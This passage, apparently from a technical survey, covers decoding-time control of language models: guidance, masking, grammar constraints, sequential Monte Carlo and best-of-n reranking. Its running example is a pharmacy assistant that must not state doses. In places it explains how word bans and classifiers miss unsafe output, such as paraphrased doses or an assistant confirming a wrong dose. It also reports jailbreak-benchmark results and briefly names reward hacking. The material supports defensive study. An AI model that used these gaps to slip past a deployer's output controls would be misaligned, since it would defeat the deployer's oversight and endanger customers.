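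The second model can even be the first one with different text in front of it. Wingate and colleagues ran the same model three times per token: once normally, once after a set of polite sentences and once after a set of offensive ones. They compared the last two runs in the same way as GeDi. The pharmacy could do this with one set of replies that refer customers to the pharmacist and another that states doses. The doses would appear only in the input to the scoring runs, which makes them less risky than example doses in a system prompt.

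### What the toxicity experiments found

Much of the early evidence about guidance comes from attempts to make models less toxic. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built what became a common test. They took 100,000 sentences from English web pages and used the first half of each as a prompt. A model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and Perspective API, a commercial classifier trained on online comments, scored them for toxicity. The main measure was the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or more.

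For GPT-2, this share was 88% on toxic prompts and 48% on non-toxic ones. If every non-toxic prompt carried the same risk, 48% would correspond to only about one toxic continuation in 39.

The following results are all for prompts that were not toxic.

| Study | Control | Without control | With control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gehman and colleagues | PPLM | 48% | 17% |
| Gehman and colleagues | Further training on non-toxic text | 48% | 23% |
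| Liu and colleagues | PPLM | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Liu and colleagues | GeDi | 52.0% | 21.7% |
| Liu and colleagues | DExperts | 52.0% | 12.8% |

The two PPLM results are hard to reconcile. PPLM was so slow that Gehman and colleagues drew only 10 continuations per prompt with it instead of 25, which gave it fewer chances to fail. If every prompt had the same risk, that change alone would cut GPT-2's 48% to about 23%. Prompts differ in risk, so the true figure would be somewhat higher, but the smaller number of draws could still explain much of PPLM's apparent success. Liu and colleagues also used a larger GPT-2 and retrained the classifier for it, which may explain some of the difference.

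A third test falls in between. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, applied PPLM to their own model with 1.4 billion parameters, and the share fell from 44% to 25%. A simple filter cut it to 5%, and adding PPLM to the filter cut it to 3%. The filter sampled up to four continuations, stopped at the first one that a separate classifier scored as very safe, and otherwise returned the safest of the four. On toxic prompts, the filter and PPLM together still left 23%.

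Human raters saw a smaller improvement than the classifier measured. When Liu and colleagues asked raters to compare pairs of texts, they judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10% more often than the reverse. Many pairs probably contained no toxic text, so this does not contradict the large fall in the table, but it shows how little difference a typical reader would notice. Welbl and colleagues found that after they had strongly reduced toxicity, human raters often considered text acceptable when the classifier still scored it as highly toxic.

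These results come from GPT-2, which had none of the safety training that chat assistants receive today, so both its starting rate and its gain from guidance may be quite different from theirs. *UniDetox* (2025) compared several controls on three open models of 6.7 to 7 billion parameters and found that the effect of DExperts varied between them. Further training on text generated for the purpose worked best on all three. But the newest of those models, LLaMA2-7B, dates from 2023, so even this comparison is weak evidence about the assistants that a pharmacy would choose in 2026. Guidance also needs the next-token probabilities, which largely limits it to models that deployers run themselves.

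### The cost to other text

Reducing toxicity also made the models worse at predicting some harmless text. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) measured this on harmless tweets using perplexity, which rises as a model gives a text less probability. A perfect control would have left the perplexity almost unchanged, but PPLM multiplied it by 2.1 on tweets in the English typical of white Americans and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

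Stronger steering widened the gap in perplexity between dialects. Without control, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on tweets in African-American English as on equivalent tweets in white-aligned English. With GeDi at the strongest setting tested, it was almost 400 times as high. At that strength, the steered model assigns almost no probability to ordinary sentences in African-American English.

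Xu and colleagues also had the models continue 50 half-tweets in each dialect and asked people to compare the continuations with unmodified GPT-2's. The judges found that the steered models stayed on topic less often when the prompt was in African-American English, and they picked GeDi's text as more on topic only half as often as with the other prompts. Simple filtering had similar side effects, so the cause was not specific to guidance.

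Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labels. People who label comments for toxicity are often unfamiliar with African-American English and mistake it for rudeness. Many toxic comments also target minorities, so those groups' names appear more often in toxic text. An attribute model learns both patterns and steers away from the dialect and the names as well as the insults. Welbl and colleagues found the same loss for text by and about marginalised groups, including positive text, across a wider range of models, demographic groups and datasets.

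The pharmacy could cause a similar problem even if its labels were unprejudiced. If most of its old replies that give doses are about children's medicines, an attribute model may learn to associate the word "child" with doses. Parents would then get vaguer answers to every question, including whether a syrup contains sugar. A falling dose rate would not reveal this, so the pharmacy should also compare the quality of its acceptable answers for different groups of customers.

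### Judging a response by its beginning

Guidance scores unfinished responses, so even a perfect attribute model can give only a probability that the finished response will have the attribute. That probability depends on how the language model tends to continue. An attribute model trained on pharmacists' replies would learn how often pharmacists go on to state a dose after "Give him", but the assistant might do so far more often. Yang and Klein avoided this mismatch in the couplet test by training their classifiers on 10 million texts generated by GPT-2, the model they were guiding.

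Some responses are also hard to recognize as unsafe early on. "Half of what you would take yourself" becomes a dose only towards the end, and an attribute model that reacts to numbers or units might score every token as safe. By the time the problem is visible, most of the sentence is already written, and the formula has no step for changing earlier tokens.

Guidance also cannot stop the assistant from continuing, because the formula only compares possible next tokens with each other. A low score matters only if another token has a higher one. Suppose the assistant has written "The usual amount for a six-year-old is" and the attribute model correctly gives each of the three possible next tokens a 1% chance of staying acceptable. Multiplying all the probabilities by the same factor and rescaling them gives the original distribution, whatever the value of ω, so the low scores have no effect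 on what the assistant writes next. Safe Beam Search has the same limitation.

### Text unlike the training data

The attribute model is trained on one collection of text and then applied to another. In *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation*, Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2023) call this mismatch inherent to controlled generation, because every new prompt produces a different distribution of responses. Their example is a classifier trained on forum posts in which rude comments contain more grammatical errors. The classifier may learn to treat bad grammar as a sign of toxicity and so miss a language model's insults, which are grammatical.

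To measure the effect, Zheng and colleagues trained a toxicity classifier on comments from a news site and tested it on text from GPT-3, with human judgements as the standard. They reported the F1 score, which is 1 only if a classifier finds every toxic text and flags nothing else. The classifier scored a mediocre 0.54 on continuations of RealToxicityPrompts and only 0.16 on responses to a second set of prompts, which asked for hostile or controversial statements by people in various professions.

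Perspective API, the classifier behind the toxicity results, may have a similar weakness. Its agreement with the human judges was 0.36 on the first set and 0.15 on the second, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In an earlier, smaller check by Gehman and colleagues, Perspective's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with their own judgements of 100 web documents, but only 0.65 for 100 texts by GPT-2. A reported fall in toxicity could therefore be larger or smaller than the real one, especially on unusual prompts.

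Zheng and colleagues tested filters, which classify complete texts. An attribute model used for guidance has the same problem and works from only part of the text, so it probably does no better. Guidance also makes the text less familiar, because it favours whatever the attribute model scores highly. Dathathri and colleagues warn that PPLM without its restraints soon produces unrealistic text that the classifier wrongly scores highly. This is a form of reward hacking, in which the score rises while the true quality falls.

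### Would a better attribute model solve this?

One objection is that these experiments used small, crude attribute models, and that better ones would predict endings more accurately and handle a wider range of text. Both the mathematics and the couplet test support this. An exact attribute term would remove every bad output, and in the couplet test a classifier trained to predict endings succeeded where PPLM failed completely. More training data also improved results. DExperts matched GeDi after training on about 650 toxic comments, and did better as Liu and colleagues added more.

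A larger attribute model is not necessarily better. In the DExperts experiment, the smallest pair of experts left toxic continuations on 11.8% of prompts and the largest pair on 12.8%. Wingate and colleagues used four sizes of GPT-2 to steer one another, and the smallest reduced toxicity most in every case. These comparisons are not quite fair to the large models, because small models may steer more strongly at the same setting. The smallest DExperts pair also produced less fluent text, which fits that explanation. Still, neither experiment suggests that a larger attribute model would solve the problem.

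Attempts to train classifiers to handle unfamiliar text better have had mixed results. Zheng and colleagues tried invariant learning, a method for finding signs of toxicity that hold across several sources. They divided the training comments into groups and penalised the classifier for performing unevenly between them, so that it would rely less on clues that worked in only one group. When they tuned the penalty's strength using only the training comments, the classifier was not significantly better than an ordinary one on either set of GPT-3 text.

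When they tuned it on samples of the text the classifier would later judge, one version improved significantly on the second set. Its average prediction error fell from 1.02 to 0.69, but its F1 score was still only 0.18. No version improved significantly on the continuations of RealToxicityPrompts, as before. Knowing what the deployed model writes seems to matter more than using a cleverer training method, though it helped only sometimes.

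A stronger attribute model also does nothing to correct its labels, including those that mistake a dialect for rudeness.

The pharmacy can collect its assistant's answers to real customers, have pharmacists label them, train the attribute model on fragments of those answers, and repeat the process whenever it changes the assistant. This should narrow both gaps for ordinary questions. It would help much less with a customer who asks for the dose as a riddle or in a mixture of two languages, because nothing in the training data would resemble the answer. Wingate and colleagues advise against using their method in any system with zero tolerance for toxic text, and the pharmacy's rule also allows no exceptions.

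## Forcing or forbidding words and formats

A hard constraint makes unwanted tokens impossible, whereas guidance usually only makes them less likely. Before each draw, the software works out which tokens the rule allows, sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the probabilities of the allowed tokens to sum to 1. This is called masking. Masking alone can keep a word out or hold the output to a format, and with a search it can also force a word in.

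### Banning words

Suppose the pharmacy bans the string "mg" and the assistant has already written "Give him 200". The base probabilities here are invented.

| Next token | Base probability | With "mg" masked |
|---|---|---|
| "mg" | 0.90 | 0 |
| "milligrams" | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| "ml" | 0.02 | 0.20 |

The banned string never appears, but every reply still states a dose. The ban also makes the wrong unit ten times as likely, because masking redistributes the banned tokens' probability among the remaining tokens.

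The pharmacy could ban "milligrams" and "ml" too, but the model could still write "half a tablet". The software also has to check the text rather than single tokens, since a model can write "m" and "g" as separate tokens. A longer list blocks more acceptable text. Even the ban on "mg" would block "We sell ibuprofen in 200 mg tablets", which doesn't tell anyone how much to take.

In *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021), Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues measured how much a word list misses. They tested a public list of offensive words, a safety classifier and Perspective API on 500 utterances from a dataset in which people tried to provoke chatbots into saying something unsafe. Precision is the share of flagged utterances that were unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe utterances that the tool flagged. The counts in the table follow from the published percentages,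 which imply that 217 of the 500 utterances were unsafe.

| Tool | Flagged | Flagged and unsafe | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 16 | 15 | 93.75% | 6.91% |
| Safety classifier | 152 | 107 | 70.39% | 49.31% |
| Perspective API | 91 | 75 | 82.42% | 34.56% |

The list was nearly always right when it flagged something, but it missed 202 of the 217 unsafe utterances. Masking the same words during generation would not have prevented those 202, because they contain none of the listed words. The two classifiers are old, so their results are weak evidence about current ones. The list's weakness doesn't depend on its age, because an insult need not contain any particular word. Dinan and colleagues give the example of "I agree with you!", which is harmless until it answers a hateful statement. Similarly, if a customer at the pharmacy asks "So 200 for a six-year-old?", the assistant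 could confirm a wrong dose by answering "Yes, that's right."

The list could still cause harm elsewhere, despite its high precision on this dataset. It includes the word "twink", so filtering with it could limit conversation in LGBTQ+ spaces.

### Requiring words

The pharmacy might want every reply to include "ask our pharmacist". Masking alone handles this badly, because the phrase could go almost anywhere and the software would have to decide when to force it. Hokamp and Liu (2017), in *Lexically Constrained Decoding for Sequence Generation Using Grid Beam Search*, solved this with a version of beam search that groups the partial replies by how many of the required tokens they contain. If the phrase is three tokens long, there are four groups, from zero to three. At each step, the software can extend a partial reply in one of three ways:

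- Add a likely token from the model, which leaves the reply in its group.
- Start a required phrase that the reply doesn't yet contain, which moves it up one group.
- Add the next token of a phrase it has already started, which also moves it up one group. A reply in the middle of a phrase has no other option.

The software keeps the k most probable replies in each group, so a reply that has just added an unlikely required word is compared only with replies that include as much of the required text. The search returns the most probable finished reply from the top group.

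Hokamp and Liu tested this on machine translation with a simulated user, who supplied up to three missing words per round from a reference translation. After three rounds, the English-to-German BLEU score, which measures overlap with the reference, rose from 18.4 to 43.9. Some of that rise is automatic because the supplied words came from the reference, but the search also seems to put words in sensible places. In *Fast Lexically Constrained Decoding with Dynamic Beam Allocation for Neural Machine Translation*, Post and Vilar (2018) found a correlation of 0.82 between the positions of required words in the output and in the reference.

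Grid beam search gets slower with each required token because each one adds another group of k replies. Post and Vilar instead divide a fixed total of k places among the groups. With ten places, their search took about 0.6 seconds per sentence, roughly three times as long as an unconstrained search, however many words it had to include.

A required word sometimes doesn't fit the sentence. In one of Post and Vilar's examples, the search had to include "weak" where it made no sense, and put it in haphazardly. In *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy*, Papay and Klinger (2026) show that grid beam search also tends to insert the easy words first and leave the hard ones to the end. Their corrected version removes this bias and finds more probable text.

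A required phrase also excludes nothing. "Give him 200 mg, or ask our pharmacist" meets the requirement.

### Following a grammar

A grammar is a set of rules that determines which strings are valid. One common use is to define JSON, a text format in which programs exchange data. A JSON schema adds further rules about which fields an output must have and what kind of value goes in each. Suppose the pharmacy's website expects an "action" field, which must be either "refer" or "product", and a "message" field with any text. The model has written `{"action": "` and the software now performs one masking step:

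1. A parser reads the text so far and determines that the next characters must begin "refer" or "product".
2. The software compares every token in the vocabulary with those two options. "refer" and "product" pass, and so does "re", because "fer" can still follow. "dose" fails.
3. It sets the failing tokens to zero and rescales the rest. If the model gave "refer" 0.30, "product" 0.15, "re" 0.05 and "dose" 0.50, the new probabilities are 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.
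4. It draws a token, passes it to the parser and starts again. The end marker stays masked until the closing brace completes the object.

Free tools such as Outlines and XGrammar do this, and popular software for running language models includes them. The method works with any way of choosing tokens (*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning*, 2023). Like guidance, it needs the next-token probabilities, so a pharmacy that rents a model without access to those probabilities depends on the provider to apply the mask.

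Tokens often don't line up with the symbols of a grammar. A model might usually write a quotation mark and the letters after it as a single token. A crude mask that handles one grammar symbol at a time would reject that token and force the model to write the mark and the letters separately, a split it rarely saw in training. According to *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024), such mismatches can significantly reduce accuracy, though a better-designed mask avoids them.

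### What the mask guarantees

If the mask is correct, every completed output obeys the grammar, even if the prompt is hostile, because the check runs outside the model and a customer's prompt can't override it. System prompts and attribute models offer no comparable guarantee.

The guarantee applies only to completed outputs, and most systems stop generating at a maximum length. If the limit falls in the middle of the "message" field, the output lacks its closing quotation mark and brace and is not valid JSON. Post and Vilar's search can also reach its length limit before it has placed every required word. The deployer therefore has to check that each output finished.

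Generation can also reach a point where the rules allow no token. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) notes that masking assumes at least one token is always allowed, unless the software can go back and change earlier tokens. A pharmacy could cause this problem by using a schema that requires a numeric product code while banning all digits.

Even a completed output is guaranteed only in form. This one is valid:

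`{"action": "refer", "message": "Give him half a tablet"}`

Adding a true-or-false field called "contains_dose" wouldn't help. The schema checks only the value's type, so the model could fill the field with "false" and state a dose in the next one.

The pharmacy can guarantee that the assistant never states a dose if it gives up free text. Suppose a pharmacist writes 40 replies and checks that none of them gives a dose. The schema allows the model to output only a number from 1 to 40, and the website displays the matching reply. The assistant can then show only text that a person has already checked. It might still pick the wrong reply and send a worried parent the opening hours, and it can't answer questions that the 40 replies don't cover. For many pharmacies that would be a good trade, although the model would do little more than choose a reply.

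### How masking changes the odds

Masking also changes how often the valid outputs appear. Suppose every reply has two words and the rule forbids "Take two". The model starts with "Ask" 40% of the time and always follows it with "us". It starts with "Take" the other 60% of the time, and follows it with "two" in 95% of those cases and "care" in 5%.

| Reply | Model alone | Model's distribution over valid replies | Token-by-token masking |
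|---|---|---|---|
| "Ask us" | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.40 |
| "Take care" | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| "Take two" | 0.57 | 0 | 0 |

The third column is the pharmacy's target, which it could reach by drawing whole replies and discarding every "Take two". Masking gives a different result because it allows "Take" as a first word, since "care" can follow, and then leaves "care" as the only option. "Take care", a reply the model would almost never give the parent, becomes the most common one.

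To get the right distribution, the software would have to apply the guidance formula at ω = 1, with validity as the attribute. The factor for each token is the chance that the model, without constraints, would go on to produce a valid output. Multiplying each token's probability by its factor gives 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for "Ask" and 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 for "Take", which rescale to the correct 0.93 and 0.07. Masking treats this factor as 1 whenever it is above zero. The exact factor is usually impractical to compute because it depends on every possible continuation.

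*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) showed the effect in Mixtral-8x7B. When asked for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, the model complied about 90% of the time. When masking restricted it to 00000 and the sixteen five-digit strings that start with 1, only 30% of its outputs ended in 1. This happened because the model started with 0 about half the time, and the grammar then allowed only 00000.

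They chose that grammar to expose the problem, and most practical formats are less likely to cause it. Still, a pharmacy that has tested its assistant in plain text should test it again after adding a schema, because the mask may have changed which answers are common.

### Correcting the distortion

Park and colleagues propose a correction, ASAp, that estimates the missing factor from earlier samples. It begins as ordinary masking. After each output, the software goes back through the tokens and subtracts the probability of the continuations it found invalid. In the two-word example, a single "Take care" lowers the factor for "Take" from 1 to 0.05, and every later draw has the right odds.

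Park and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the exact values as the number of samples grows, but this can take a very long time. They drew 2,000 samples for each problem from Mistral-7B. On one programming problem where ASAp converged quickly, 1,588 of its samples were correct, compared with 12 for masking. On another, where it converged slowly, only 69 were correct, compared with 363 for masking. ASAp's first output for any prompt is no better than masking's, so it is of little use in a chat assistant that answers each question once.

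A faster correction estimates the factor in advance. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) drew 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar and recorded the parser's state at every token, along with whether the finished output was valid. They then trained a small model to predict validity from that state and the next token. During generation, this model only reweights tokens that the mask allows, so the format is still guaranteed to be valid. Averaged across grammars, the KL divergence from the correct distribution (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) was four to five times lower than with masking alone. Generation took at most 1.25 times as long as with masking alone, while ASAp was up to 20 times slower than masking.

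Another approach is to generate several outputs side by side and move effort towards the promising ones. Lew, Tan and colleagues (2023) applied this technique, sequential Monte Carlo, to language models in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) developed it further in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*. The software starts with several empty outputs of equal weight and repeats three steps:

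1. Extend each partial output by one token, using the mask.
2. Multiply its weight by the share of the model's probability that the mask left in place at that step.
3. Draw a new set of the same size from the current outputs, with chances proportional to their weights, and make the weights equal again. Outputs with high weights tend to be copied, and those with low weights tend to disappear.

Suppose that of ten replies to the parent, four begin with "Ask" and six with "Take". At the next token, the mask leaves all of the probability after "Ask" but only 0.05 of it after "Take". The total weights are then 4 for "Ask us" and 6 × 0.05 = 0.3 for "Take care", so each new draw has a 0.3/4.3, or 7%, chance of being "Take care", which matches the correct distribution. In practice, the starting split varies from run to run, and the approximation improves with more outputs.

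The second step can also include tests too slow to run on every token in the vocabulary. Loula and colleagues tried this on several kinds of structured output, with ten partial outputs at a time. One task was to turn a question into an SQL database query, and the extra test checked that each column belonged to the table in the query. Another was to write the formal goal of a planning problem, and the test simulated the plan to see whether it reached that goal. Both tasks used Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion parameters.

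| Method | Database queries correct | Planning goals correct |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 53.1% | 6.3% |
| Masking with a grammar | 55.9% | 8.6% |
| Sequential Monte Carlo with the extra test | 62.0% | 41.9% |

With masking, about 44% of the database queries were grammatical but wrong. Applying the weights without the third step or the extra test raised accuracy on queries to 59.7% but did not significantly change accuracy on planning goals. Loula and colleagues suggest that masking may distort code-like outputs less than ordinary prose. For planning goals, the third step mattered more than the extra test. With the third step but no test, 40.1% of the goals were correct, almost as many as with both, compared with at most 28.9% with the test but not the third step.

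These are small models by current standards, and larger ones may benefit less. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) found that a well-matched constraint helped a 2-billion-parameter model more than a 32-billion-parameter one.

The pharmacy could run a dose classifier at the end of each sentence and give a weight of zero to any partial reply it flags. Copies of the other replies would replace the flagged one, so the software could abandon a reply that had gone wrong, which guidance can't do. But a reply containing a dose that the classifier missed would keep its full weight and might be copied several times. If the classifier flagged all ten replies, none would be left to copy, and the pharmacy would need to send a fixed message instead.

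## Choosing among sampled responses by relevance or appropriateness

Sequential Monte Carlo drops weak replies while the model is still writing them. A simpler method leaves generation alone, waits for several finished replies and returns one of them. Chatbot researchers called this generate-and-rank, and its most common form today is best-of-n:

1. Sample n responses to the same input, each drawn independently from the reference model (the language model before any control).
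2. Give each response y a score r(x, y), which can also depend on the customer's message x.
3. Return the response with the highest score, breaking ties at random, and discard the rest.

The software can sample the candidates in parallel, so the customer doesn't have to wait n times as long. The scorer also evaluates the complete reply, including the end of "half of what you would take yourself". But the procedure returns the candidate with the highest score, and for years chatbot researchers designed scores for a problem quite unlike the pharmacy's.

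### Scores that penalise bland replies

Early neural chatbots gave too many empty answers. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained a model on film subtitles. Its most probable reply to "How old are you?" was "I don't know", while "Twenty-five" ranked much lower. Four stock phrases made up 32% of the model's replies to their test messages.

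Their remedy was to score each reply by how much it has to do with the message:

score = log p(y|x) − λ log p(y)

Here p(y) is the probability of the reply regardless of the message, and λ sets the penalty for replies that would fit almost anywhere. By Bayes' rule, the following score ranks the candidates in the same order:

(1 − λ) log p(y|x) + λ log p(x|y)

The new term, p(x|y), is the probability of the message given the reply. "Twenty-five" makes a question about age fairly likely, whereas "I don't know" could follow nearly any question. To compute this term, Li and colleagues trained a second model with messages and replies swapped. They used beam search to generate about 200 or more candidates per message, then reranked them using both models and a term for length.

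On Twitter conversations, reranking raised the BLEU score (overlap with human replies) from 4.31 to 5.22 and more than doubled the variety of word pairs. Human judges also favoured the reranked replies by a small but significant margin, though they were instructed to prefer specific replies to generic ones. On film dialogue, BLEU rose only from 1.28 to 1.44, because a ranker can return only what the model has sampled, and most of those candidates were already bland. Applying a version of the penalty during generation raised BLEU to 1.74.

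This score would penalize the reply the pharmacy wants, "Ask the pharmacist," which is bland by design because it fits any question about medicines. Suppose that reply has probability 0.60 after the parent's question and 0.20 across all messages, while the correct dose has probabilities of 0.25 and 0.01 (the figures across all messages are invented). With λ = 0.5, the score ranks replies by p(y|x)/√p(y), which is about 1.3 for the referral and 2.5 for the dose, so the ranker would return the dose whenever both were among the candidates.

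### Ranking by probability

Google's chatbot Meena used a much simpler score, the probability the model assigned to each response. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) sampled 20 candidates at a temperature of 0.88 and returned the most probable one. Sampling made the candidates varied, and ranking removed the odd results that sampling sometimes produces. Beam search on the same model mostly produced variations on "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean."

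People labelled each reply as sensible or not, and each sensible reply as specific to the conversation or not. The average of the two percentages was about 10 points higher with 20 candidates than with one. With 400 candidates, however, replies were less often sensible than with 20, and specificity improved little. Adiwardana and colleagues don't explain the drop, but a likely reason is that the most probable of 400 samples is close to what beam search would find, and therefore similarly poor.

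In Meena, a rule that removed candidates repeating an earlier turn raised the average from 74% to 79%, half the gain from using 20 candidates. The rule tested the output directly, without using the ranking score. Meena also had a separate classifier to remove offensive candidates, because a reply's probability does not indicate whether it is offensive.

An evasive chatbot can easily score well if its replies are rated only on whether they are sensible, and not on whether they are specific. Adiwardana and colleagues built a bot that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". People judged none of its replies specific but 70% of them sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot.

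### Learning from rejected candidates

By 2021, chatbot builders were training separate models to rank candidate replies. *Viola* (Cho, Shbita and colleagues, 2021) describes a system entered in Amazon's Alexa Prize, a contest for spoken conversation. Several language models and a set of templates each proposed replies. Simple filters removed repetitive or offensive ones, and a ranker chose from the rest. Cho and colleagues divided the task into producing at least one good candidate and making sure the ranker could find it.

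Their first ranker, a ready-made Amazon tool, estimated the probability that each reply was erroneous, and the system returned the candidate with the lowest estimate. They later switched to a poly-encoder, a model that turns the conversation and each candidate into vectors and compares them. To test the rankers, they labelled about 60,000 candidates from real conversations as good or bad.

| Ranker | Good reply chosen |
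|---|---|
| Random choice | 54.9% |
| Lowest estimated probability of error | 57.3% |
| Poly-encoder as supplied | 58.2% |
| Poly-encoder trained with replies to other messages as bad examples | 59.1% |
| Poly-encoder trained with rejected candidates for the same message as bad examples | 69.5% |

Choosing the reply least likely to be erroneous was barely better than choosing at random. The large gain came from the choice of bad examples used in training. A reply taken from another conversation is usually off topic, so a ranker can learn to reject it without learning much about quality. In use, the ranker has to distinguish between candidates for the same message, which are mostly on topic. A pharmacy training its own ranker should therefore use doses its assistant actually gave as the bad examples, paired with acceptable replies to the same questions.

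Users' ratings rose from 3.36 to 3.40 in the week after the last ranker went live. Other parts of the system were changing during the contest, so the ranker may not have caused all of the increase.

Even the best of these rankers would be unsuitable for the pharmacy. The annotators assumed that every candidate was factually correct and judged only whether it suited a friendly conversation, so they could have rated a pleasant response as good even if it gave the wrong dose. Contest rules also forbade medical advice, so Cho and colleagues used simple pattern matching, rather than the ranker, to detect medical questions. Viola answered these with a template that referred the user to an expert.

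### Relevance and appropriateness

Relevance is how well a response addresses the message, and appropriateness is whether the deployer allows the response. The two often agree, since an insult is usually also a poor answer, but they conflict on the parent's question because the most relevant reply would give a dose, which the pharmacy forbids.

Suppose a relevance scorer ranks every reply that contains a dose above every reply that doesn't. Best-of-n then returns a dose if at least one of the n candidates contains one, which has probability 1 − 0.74ⁿ. With a perfect appropriateness scorer, which ranks replies containing a dose below all others, best-of-n returns a dose only if every candidate contains one, which has probability 0.26ⁿ.

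| Candidates | Dose returned, relevance scorer | Dose returned, perfect appropriateness scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 26% |
| 2 | 45% | 6.8% |
| 4 | 70% | 0.46% |
| 8 | 91% | 0.002% |

The model and the customer are the same in both columns, so only the score determines whether more candidates make the assistant break the rule more or less often. A pharmacy that buys a "response quality" ranker to improve its assistant could, with four candidates, nearly triple how often it gives doses, and its customers might rate the answers more highly.

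Google's LaMDA kept the two judgements apart. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, point out that a chatbot can score well on quality and still be unsafe. They trained the same model both to write candidates and to judge them, using labels from paid raters. The software first removed candidates whose predicted safety was below a threshold and then ranked the rest by a weighted sum:

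quality = 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

With invented probabilities for three of the pharmacy's candidates, the sum works out as follows:

| Candidate | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referral to the pharmacist | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3.25 |
| Product information | 0.90 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.60 |
| Correct dose | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 3.95 |

The candidate that gives the dose ranks highest on quality alone. If a safety filter trained on the pharmacy's rule removes it first, the candidate with the product information ranks highest. Filtering first excludes any candidate that fails the safety test, however relevant it is. If safety were instead added to the sum as a fourth term, a high enough quality score could make up for a low safety score.

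Thoppilan and colleagues found that making the model larger improved quality but did much less for safety. Training on the raters' labels improved both, though the model's replies remained less safe than human ones. The safety labels followed Google's general principles, such as avoiding harm and unfair bias. A reply giving a correct dose of ibuprofen might well pass, so the pharmacy would need labels for its own rule.

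### Reward models and a ranker for safety

Most deployers who use best-of-n today score candidates with a reward model. According to Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, this is typically a language model that developers have trained further on pairs of responses, with a record of which one people preferred. The usual training method assumes that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B depends on the difference between their scores:

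P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If response A's score is 2 points higher than response B's, the model predicts that 88% of people would prefer A. Adding 10 points to both scores would not change that prediction, because only the difference between them matters. The scores therefore suit best-of-n, which uses only the order of the candidates, but having the top score is no evidence that a response is acceptable.

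A preference between two responses combines relevance and appropriateness into one number. Many people would prefer a correct dose to "ask the pharmacist" because the dose answers the question. A reward model trained on their choices would probably rank these two responses as the relevance scorer does, even if it gave low scores to insults and weapon-making instructions.

Safety Representation Ranking, or SRR, scores candidates for safety alone. Du, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing LLM Safe Alignment with Safety Representation Ranking*, base the score on the language model's hidden states (its internal activations), because these may contain signs of danger that the words alone do not show. The method works like this:

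1. Run the user's request and each candidate through the unchanged language model, and take one vector for each from a layer about a quarter of the way up.
2. Shorten the vectors and pass them all together through a small network with fewer than 5 million parameters, so that each candidate's new vector reflects the request and the rival candidates.
3. Score each candidate by the cosine similarity between its new vector and the request's, a number from −1 to 1 that depends on the angle between them.
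4. Return the candidate with the highest score.

Training changes only the small network. It converts the candidates' scores into probabilities and pushes them towards a target that divides all the probability equally among the safe candidates. The pharmacy could train such a ranker with little computing power, but only for a model whose hidden states it can read.

In the main test, the ranker chose between one safe and one harmful answer to each request. It was right about 88% of the time on two collections of harmful requests, HarmBench and SorryBench, and 90% on a third, JailbreakBench. A reward model based on GPT-2 scored between 45% and 62%, but it is a weak baseline because random choice would score 50%. When Du and colleagues trained the ranker on one collection and tested it on another, its accuracy averaged between 77% and 86%.

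The gains were smaller when the ranker chose among answers that Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B produced in live use under attack. The table compares the average share of safe choices for the ranker and for the model's most probable answer.

| Requests | Most probable answer | Answer chosen by SRR |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 68.5% | 73.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 24.6% | 39.0% |
| SorryBench | 65.3% | 76.7% |

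Part of the gap probably arises because the main test always included a safe answer among the candidates. A live model under attack may produce only harmful ones, leaving even a perfect ranker with no safe answer to choose. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their method partly depends on the model producing varied candidates.

The training labels may be another cause. Du and colleagues sorted the training answers by keywords, treating words such as "Sorry" and "unable" as signs of safety and "sure" and "certainly" as signs of harm. The ranker may therefore have learned mainly to tell refusals from agreement. That would fit its score of 52.5% on a test of social bias, where answers differ in fairness rather than in whether they refuse. It would also explain why choosing among ten answers to mathematics problems left accuracy almost unchanged, at about 69%. Such a ranker might only partly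 enforce the pharmacy's rule. It could favor a referral because it resembles a refusal, but it could also favor an answer that apologizes and then suggests a dose, such as "Sorry, I'm not a doctor, though half a tablet is usual".

### What best-of-n achieves with a perfect score

If the score measures exactly what the deployer cares about, three mathematical results describe how much best-of-n can change the output.

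The win rate is the chance that the returned response scores higher than a single new draw from the reference model. With n candidates, it is n/(n + 1) if ties have probability zero. The candidates and the new draw all come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to have the highest score. The new draw has it with probability 1/(n + 1), and otherwise the best of the n candidates wins. The win rate is therefore 80% with four candidates and 94% with 16, so the first few candidates bring most of the gain.

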